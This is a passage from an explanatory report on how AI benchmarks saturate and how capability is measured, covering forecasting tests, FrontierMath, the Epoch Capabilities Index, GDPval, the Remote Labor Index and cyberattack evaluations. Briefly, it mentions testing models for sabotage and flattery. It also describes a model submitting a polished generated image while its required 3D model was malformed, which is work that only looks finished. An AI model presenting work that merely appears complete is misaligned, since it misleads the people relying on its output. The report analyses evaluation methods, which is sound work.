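Forecasting tests go further, because the answers don't exist when the model takes the test. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

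B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks new questions about prediction markets and data such as economic statistics. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. On a straight-line extrapolation, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from late 2025 to early 2028. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the human lead may already be gone.

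No model can memorise the outcome of next year's election, but a model with web access can copy somebody else's forecast, such as the odds on a prediction market. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but it doesn't show that the model can work out the odds on its own.

Forecasting also has a ceiling, and nobody knows where it is. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, which has an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 75% averages 0.2125. Separating the two with 95% confidence would take about 1,300 independent questions like this one, and more than 5,000 if the error were 2.5 points instead of 5. As models approach the limit of what anyone can predict, they will become hard to rank, even though their scores will still be well short of perfect.

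The main drawback of forecasting questions is the wait for answers. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about 11 weeks. At that pace, a tested model will be four or five versions out of date by the time a one-year question has an answer. Questions about next week have answers sooner, but scores on them may depend more on following the news closely than on understanding slow changes.

Comparing scores from different dates is also harder. If a model scores better in October than its predecessor did in April, the October questions may have been easier. The organisers can give both models the October questions, if the old model is still available, or estimate each question's difficulty from how other forecasters did. Either way, forecasting tests are limited by how long it takes to learn the outcomes, and faster AI progress makes this a bigger problem.

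### How to mark a problem that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem can't have a leaked answer either, and a solution is valuable in itself. But solutions are hard to mark. Epoch AI has two ways of marking them, which it uses in two separate benchmarks.

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One example is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table with 668 rows and columns in which every entry is 1 or −1. For any two rows, the products of the entries in matching positions must add up to zero. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but it can't try every table.

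Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. Most can confirm that an object has the right properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so the highest possible score is unknown.

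The set had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI (2026) reports in its change log that it removed three problems that month, two because their verifiers might not recognise a correct solution and one because it turned out not to be notable enough. In August, it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to a team of three people and Claude.

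Credit is often less clear than this. Another team used AI to solve a well-known problem about the mathematical group M23, and one team member thought nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch at first credited the humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but didn't work alone.

The second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. The model must write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program called Comparator checks every step. The model can prove or disprove each conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a valid task.

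A Lean check is much stronger evidence than a verifier's numerical test. But somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Epoch took the statements for 50 of the 68 problems from a Google DeepMind library. AI wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom reviewed them.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's website changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years before. A model may therefore seem to have made a discovery when it has only found an old paper. The risk is lower for the 68 chosen problems, because most have received a lot of attention from mathematicians.

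Lean also makes the test harder in a way that has little to do with discovery. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof of another Erdős conjecture that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that Lean's library didn't yet include. A model could therefore solve a problem but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

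### Two out of 68

Epoch gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
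| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only the first two count towards the official score of 3%. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the set. Astra disproved this.

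The computation for the five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. So the score depends on the budget as well as the model. It also depends on tracking costs accurately. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the real cost was $405.

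These results are excellent evidence that AI can solve serious open problems, but they are a poor way to rank the models. Four of the five models tie at zero, although Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an overall capability score of 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

Models with quite different abilities can all score zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would score zero on the whole set about half the time, and one with a 3% chance would still do so 13% of the time. Scores near zero on this test therefore separate models poorly, as scores near the top of MMLU do. Astra's lead is more solid than two solutions suggest, because it solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, but the set can't rank the other four models.

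### Problems that work only once

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026). The count includes solutions from anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so it is not a model's score. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs earlier that month. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the company had asked one unreleased model to try about 4,000 problems. At 17 solutions in about two months, the other 51 would be solved in another six months, though they are probably harder.

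Published solutions can leak into the training data of later models. Epoch removes solved problems from Open Problems for this reason and doesn't report percentage scores there. For the Erdős set, it suggests ignoring problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing models on the rest.

This keeps the test clean but discards much of what it has measured. On the 51 problems still open at the end of October, GPT-6 Astra's official score is zero, because both of its successes are among the 17. A new model that solved two of the 51 would look better than Astra, but nobody could tell how much better, because Astra failed all 51. Solved problems still have one use, since Epoch would take a later model's failure on a problem that Astra solved as a sign that the later model is weaker at mathematics.

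The limit here is the supply of problems with solutions that a computer can check. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI has described finding such problems as the bottleneck for Open Problems, and he doesn't think AI systems are good at finding them. Lean makes many more problems eligible, but the supply of good ones may still shrink. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao compares what is happening to mining a non-renewable resource. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas if even a rumour can set off a rush of AI attempts.

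Mathematicians will keep asking new questions, but a new question has no record of failed attempts. Even the lowest tier of Open Problems only includes problems that were posed at least 10 years ago and that two independent teams have worked on, so a question from 2026 can't qualify until 2036. Epoch could drop the rule, but that would make it much harder to tell whether a model had solved a difficult problem or just one that nobody had tried.

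## Can old benchmarks be combined into a scale that lasts?

A test of school arithmetic and a test of research mathematics each separate models over only part of the range of ability, but together they cover more of it. If researchers can work out how much harder one test is than the other, they can put a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 on the same scale, even if no single benchmark could usefully compare them. Ho and colleagues designed their S-shaped curve for this purpose. They look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

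### Linking two tests through one model

Suppose models A and B have taken an easy test, and models B and C have taken a hard one. Both tests have a slope of 4, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 0.55 |
| C | not taken | 60% | 1.20 |

A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which can serve as the zero of the scale. B scores 90% on the same test, which puts it (ln 9)/4, or 0.55 units, higher. B scores only 10% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is another 0.55 units above B, at 1.10. C scores 60% on the hard test, which puts it (ln 1.5)/4, or 0.10 units, above that test's difficulty, at 1.20.

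A and C have no test in common, but C is 1.2 units ahead of A on the combined scale. The curve predicts that C would score 99% on the easy test and A would score 1% on the hard one, so neither test alone could have measured the distance between them well.

This works only because B took both tests. Without B, the hard test and C could shift together to anywhere on the scale. The link is also weaker when the shared model scores near the top or bottom of a test. With a slope of 4, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.01 units of capability, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.18. That is about four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. A few faulty items in a nearly saturated test can therefore shift the capability estimate of every model that depends on the link.

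### What the combined scale shows

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect the benchmarks to each other. The fitted curves typically differ from the actual scores by about 10 percentage points.

On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues round this to 0.6 in their summary. The estimate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks they include. When they dropped random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times, the median was 0.54 a year. It depends more on the period covered, since adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered it to 0.42.

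Capability on this scale also predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), although the horizons were not used to build the scale. A gain of 0.55 units, about a year's progress, corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, which means the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because almost any two measures that rise from year to year will correlate.

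Ho and colleagues also simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of capability growth. When the doubling applied to all models and the scores were moderately noisy, their method detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

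The drawback is the 38% false alarm rate mentioned earlier. If there were a one-in-ten chance that growth had doubled, and the method never missed a doubling, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The ECI uses different units. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then uses a Bayesian fit to give every other model a range of plausible values relative to those two (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

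In Epoch AI's table of models up to August 2026, the highest ECI score is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Zvi reported in November that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's latest Fable model on the ECI but scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's composite index (*AI #195*).

The estimates are less precise for newer models:

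| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 5.7 |

An interval of 5.7 points covers about five months of progress. Saturation may contribute to the widening of the intervals, but they would probably widen anyway, because GPT-5's score has no uncertainty by definition and each new model is further from it. The intervals also make two recent models look harder to compare than they are, since an error in the upper part of the scale would move both in the same direction. Still, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of one another, which is too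 close to rank them with confidence.

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI has also published an early edition, whose newest models are from September 2025, and comparing it with the later table shows how far scores have moved:

| Model | Early edition | Later table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
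| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

The last two changes are partly artificial, because the early edition rated each reasoning setting separately and the later one gives a single score per model. But they still affect comparisons between models released a few months apart. GPT-5 was about 5.4 points ahead of o3 in the early edition, with both at their high setting, and is 2.9 points ahead in the later table. The apparent progress between April and August 2025 has therefore shrunk by almost half. The long trend is much steadier, since GPT-4's score moved by only half a point.

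### One number for many skills

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. If so, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

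In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. It explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark he lists. Burnham had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The second-best weighted sum gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised that this pattern described Claude. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it persisted in later models. In May 2026, Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general scores predicted, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had closed most of the gap in mathematics (Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at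 software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026)).

The common factor probably looks stronger than it is among the best models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of general ability, with variance G, and a skill specific to that benchmark, with variance S. The correlation between two benchmarks is then

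correlation = G / (G + S)

If G is 4 and S is 1, the correlation is 0.8. If the leading models of one season differ only a quarter as much in general ability but just as much in specific skills, G falls to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.2. A single number can therefore summarize three years of progress well but still be a poor guide to which of this month's models is better at a particular job. For example, two models with nearly equal ECI scores solved 14% and 48% of the chess puzzles.

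Burnham also asks why the common factor exists. One underlying ability may improve all the skills, or the skills may be unrelated and developers may improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case, but the scale may not last as long if the skills are unrelated. Developers could change their priorities, and a rise in the index would then be weaker evidence of improvement in skills that its benchmarks don't test. Burnham sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. He suggests testing it with an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained models for, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

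The common factor also appears in many benchmarks meant to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many of them correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Such benchmarks add little to a capability scale. The scale also can't replace tests for sabotage or flattery, because these behaviours may get better or worse as models become more capable.

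### Scores that developers choose to publish

Many of the scores in the index come from the companies that built the models, which may publish only the results that make their models look good. Suppose a model's scores vary around the curve by 10 percentage points, and its developer publishes only the better half of a large set of results. The published scores will be about 8 points too high on average. That would raise the model's ECI by about 1.5 points near the middle of a steep benchmark, and by about 4 on shallow benchmarks. At 14 points a year, this is between one and four months of progress.

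If every developer reported results selectively to the same degree, the benchmarks would look easier in the fit, but comparisons between models would hardly change. Comparisons become biased when some developers are more selective than others. Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are favorable to the model. This reduces the bias, but only on benchmarks that someone other than the developer has run.

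Ho and colleagues tested for a related bias. They estimated model capabilities separately from recent benchmarks that a major developer had reported at least once and from recent benchmarks that none had reported. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The comparison also can't show whether a company reports a benchmark when one model does well on it and omits it when the next model does badly.

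Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also tune models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate the index even if they published everything. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far behind those models are.

### When every component is saturated

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". This is true when any single component benchmark saturates, because the scale has no maximum and the saturated benchmark still helps to place older and weaker models. But if the best models saturate all the components, the index can't tell them apart.

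Epoch AI gives the details of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and very different slopes. ARC-AGI is steep, with a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Their curves predict the following differences in score between two models that are 3 ECI points apart:

| ECI of the two models | Difference on ARC-AGI | Difference on WeirdML |
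|---|---|---|
| 150 and 153 | 10.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 165 and 168 | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 180 and 183 | 0.03 points | 1.2 points |

On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a plain comparison of averages would need about 110 items to separate the first pair with 95% confidence, 1,700 for the second and 39,000 for the third. Combining ten such benchmarks would provide ten times as many items, but it wouldn't remove the faulty ones, which would obscure a difference of 0.03 points.

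Epoch's scale depends on unsaturated tests, because a model gets a score only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%. If progress continues at 14 ECI points a year, the best models take about 18 months to cross that range on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. To keep four such benchmarks in range at all times, people would have to release two or three a year, each just as the best models reached 10% on it. With benchmarks as shallow as WeirdML, which take almost four years to cross, one a year would be enough. These are minimums, and a precise ranking would need more. If the rate of progress doubled, the number of new benchmarks required would also double.

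The simulations by Ho and colleagues include such a supply, with benchmarks that keep getting harder at the old pace after capability growth doubles. These can reveal the acceleration within a few months, but if the faster growth continued for years, the models would become too capable for the benchmarks to measure.

Each new benchmark also has to overlap with the old ones. If only the newest models can solve any of it, nearly all scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such tests. Running several models of intermediate ability on both the old and new tests solves this, but only if those models are still available.

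Private benchmarks make the overlap harder to achieve. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores can't be compared with Epoch's because too few results connect the internal and public data. Anthropic may be able to measure its new models after the public benchmarks saturate, but outsiders can't place those measurements on the public scale.

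## What can a hand-built benchmark show that a general method cannot?

People can use a combined scale to compare models across several years, but it can't measure an ability that none of its component tests measure. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can do a freelancer's work or carry out a whole cyberattack usually has to build a test for it. These tests take a lot of expert work, and some of their builders think that work also keeps the tests useful for longer.

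### GPQA's two years

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts. Greg Burnham said on an Epoch AI podcast that many experts reviewed each question and tried to answer each other's questions, so the builders knew, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. His colleague Tom Adamczewski added that the questions are "Google-proof", meaning that a person with full web access still has to combine several facts and reason about them.

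According to Burnham, GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and models didn't really saturate it until the winter of 2025, even though reasoning models arrived in between. OpenAI's o1 raised GPQA scores sharply but left room for improvement, while it completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks that were supposed to be hard. Burnham gives GPQA as an example of expensive expert effort that was worth paying for.

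His dates have proved fairly accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* lists results from December 2025 for GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% and human experts had scored 69.7%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed six recent models with scores between 92.6% and 96.0%. With 198 questions, the 3.4-point gap between the best and worst of these has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a plain comparison can't separate even those two with 95% confidence.

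The cross-checking clearly helped keep faulty items out of GPQA, since a model can hardly score 96% unless nearly all the reference answers are right. GPQA therefore lost little headroom to such items, while SWE-bench Verified probably lost about 16 points. But careful checking doesn't slow the models' progress. GPQA probably stayed useful after o1 because its questions were hard, which may also be why the expert-curated benchmarks in the study of 60 were less saturated than others.

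Even while GPQA was still useful, a model's score on it fluctuated with the wording of the prompt. Wei considers it a good test but finds it hard to use for that reason.

### Two tests of paid work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared AI models with professionals at office work. They chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. An expert in the same occupation grades a model's work by comparing it with a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

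*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses existing projects, most of them from the freelance website Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's work. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
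| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them | Finished projects, mostly freelance |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Typical results | Documents, spreadsheets, emails | Designs, 3D models, animations, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Each score is the share of results that graders judged at least as good as the human version. The later GDPval score is for GPT-5.5 and comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, don't include GDPval.

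The later Remote Labor Index score is Claude Fable 5's, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had reported 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model.

Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores comes from a better setup. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. By July 2026, Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work before submission.

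### Why GDPval neared saturation first

The best GDPval score rose by 37 points and the best Remote Labor Index score by only 13, but comparing points exaggerates the difference in progress. On an S-shaped curve, a model's position depends on ln(score / (1 − score)), which rose from −0.1 to 1.7 for the best GDPval score in about half a year and from −3.7 to −1.7 for the best Remote Labor Index score in about nine months. These increases are similar, although the two curves may have different slopes. GDPval neared saturation first mainly because models could already match professionals on almost half of its tasks when it came out.

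If progress on the Remote Labor Index continued at the same rate, the best score would reach 90% around the end of 2027. This is a rough guess, since developers can't keep getting the same gains from larger budgets and better software.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) says models score low on the Remote Labor Index because its projects take people longer and because models are worse at images and sound than at text. The Center for AI Safety later checked the first explanation and found no support for it. Models succeeded at least as often on projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones. They could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours.

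The second reason fits the evidence better. Among the failures, Mazeika and colleagues found a house that looked different from one view to the next and 8-second videos where the client had asked for 8 minutes. Successes included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to the research and writing that make up most of GDPval.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because the work of ever stronger models could replace the human work as the baseline. But the scale would then depend, like Chatbot Arena's, on whether graders can tell which work is better. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. If there were only two possible verdicts and the experts' mistakes were independent, each expert would pick the better work about 82% of the time, so a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of its comparisons.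 The score would also no longer measure how models compare with people, which is what GDPval was built to do.

### What a perfect GDPval score would show

If a model matched or beat the professionals on every GDPval task, Brand and Burnham would expect office workers to delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers do with coding agents. They wouldn't expect AI to take over whole jobs.

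One reason is that each GDPval request contains everything the model needs to know about the task, while workers often have to find out what their task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require communication between people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

The win rate also doesn't measure how serious the losses are. A report that loses because of clumsy formatting counts the same as one that loses because of an error that would cost the client a fortune. An employer can tolerate many formatting problems but very few errors that expensive, so two models with the same win rate could need very different amounts of supervision.

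### Finished work that only looks right

The Remote Labor Index also provides some of the clearest evidence that expert grading can be hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge that opens the files in the relevant software and inspects them as a client would. The researchers adjusted it until it accepted about as much work from four older systems as people did, then tried it on two newer models:

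| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help track relative progress. But someone who relied on it to estimate how much freelance work AI could do would have been wrong by a factor of two or three. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D model, and AI agents are still weak at using the software this requires.

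The human grading is also less reliable than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators with more time.

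### Tests for a specific danger

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show why a decision about a particular danger needs a test of that danger. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. On a new test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Someone who looked only at the general index would have seen no reason to guard Astra more closely than Sol.

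A model can also be dangerous in one area and not in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. The company may need different protections for each area, and an average across the three would hide which ones it needs.

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, which takes 32 steps. In April 2026 a model completed all 32 for the first time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well (the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%), but even one success shows that a model can complete the attack under those conditions.

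Tests of the separate skills could easily miss this change. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would complete the whole attack 3% of the time. At 96% per step, it would complete the attack 27% of the time, but a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of just six points near the top of its scale. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry a failed step.

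Specialists also know things that a model writing the test may not. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) explains that testing for national security threats starts with experts deciding which threats matter most. Some of these experts need security clearances and may not be free to tell the developer everything they find. Secret information is unlikely to be in a model's training data, so a general method could miss the most dangerous part of the problem.

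### After a threshold test saturates

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an established test that uses known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. OpenAI also had experts test Astra without its usual safeguards. They found that the model could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected browsers, and OpenAI concluded that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

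Anthropic also turned to expert judgement, surveying its employees when its automated research tests became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. But OpenAI could also renew its test, because people keep finding new software flaws and it is fairly easy to check whether an attack works. Anthropic had no similar supply of research tasks with a clear pass mark. This suggests that a general method can renew a threshold test if somebody has already defined the danger precisely and success is easy to check.

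### Do benchmarks overstate usefulness?

Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about how far to trust even a well-made benchmark. Burnham thinks the main problem is that readers expect too much. If a model does well on GPQA, it can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, and he sees no reason to assume more. He makes the same point about GDPval, whose name can make people think of the whole economy.

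Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions correctly, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed. He admits that he was naive, but he thinks people keep designing tests to capture something broad, and models then do well on them with less practical benefit than expected. He suspects that long, messy work may be inherently difficult to fit into a benchmark, in which case better tests would shrink the gap between scores and practical benefit without closing it.

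Burnham replies that the effects have been large, and points to investment in AI and the revenue it earns. He also mentions Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which once appeared on a list of signs that human-level AI had arrived. Solving them showed that computers had overcome a real obstacle to using language, though it didn't transform the world overnight. Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there.

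They agree that good results carry over to very similar tasks, but Adamczewski argues that nobody can say exactly how similar a task has to be. The way people build benchmarks supports him, because they tend to remove tasks that are hard to specify or grade. The Remote Labor Index started with 64 categories of freelance work and ended with 23, excluding tutoring, team projects and anything else that requires talking to a client. If AI is worse at the excluded work, the score will overstate how well it does freelance work as a whole. SWE-bench scores may also overstate how well AI does real work, since METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests.

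But a benchmark can also understate how useful AI is. A client who receives a nearly finished animation can ask for changes, and a freelancer can save several hours by starting from an AI's rough draft. Both the animation and the draft would count as failures on the Remote Labor Index. Its low scores show that AI rarely completes such projects alone, but they don't measure how much it helps people complete them.

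### When expert effort isn't enough

Expert effort doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is valid. According to Anthropic, eight people spent six months building BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 on it, which means no bias, and the company thought it had made progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, looked beyond the score and found that the models weren't answering the questions at all.

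Wei used Natural Questions, a set of search questions, for a long time but stopped after GPT-4. When GPT-4's answer differed from the reference answer, the reference was more likely to be wrong.

A test can also lose relevance while models still have room to improve on it. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to write an analysis forecasting the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model can now look up what happened, so a good answer is no longer evidence that it can forecast. At least two other tasks rely on web pages that have become inaccessible, and Brand and Burnham expect this number to grow.

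Wei gives another example from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes tasks such as recommending films and closing brackets correctly. The tasks were difficult, and larger models did better on them, but a good score didn't support any important conclusion about a model's intelligence.

### The same target with a more general method

A more general method can sometimes try to measure the same thing. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US government's list of what people do in each occupation. That is more than four times as many tasks as GDPval, whose builders used the same list to check their coverage. Mertens and colleagues found that AI mostly improves steadily across all these tasks, not in sudden jumps on a few. With so many tasks, they could look for this pattern across many more kinds of work than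 a typical hand-built benchmark covers.

The study still needed over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, because a list of occupations can provide tasks but not a way to judge the answers. Text tasks also leave out most of the design work in the Remote Labor Index, where models are weakest.

Researchers can sometimes borrow the grading as well. Burnham's favourite example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which two judges mark each proof using detailed instructions. Google submitted its model's solutions anonymously, and judges marked them in the same way. Burnham suggests doing this with short-story competitions and scientific peer review. Experts still have to do the work, but the contest or journal has already organised it, and much of it would happen anyway.

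### A perfect score on the first day

A hand-built test can take so long to make that models saturate it before its release. It can still answer the question it was built for. If a model passes all n tasks, and they are a random sample of some kind of work, then with 95% confidence its success rate on that work is at least

0.05^(1/n)

This is 97% for 100 tasks and 94% for 50. An employer deciding whether to delegate that work learns more from this figure than from a score of 40% on a harder test of different work.

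A perfect score doesn't show how much harder the tasks could get before the model failed. Burnham therefore suggests publishing a few of the hardest items early. If models already solve them, the builders can report that result and start on a harder test instead of spending months finishing the easier one.

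## How should evaluation effort be divided?

Builders spend months finishing a test, as well as money on experts and computation. Few publish complete figures, but the available ones are enough to show which parts are large and which are growing.

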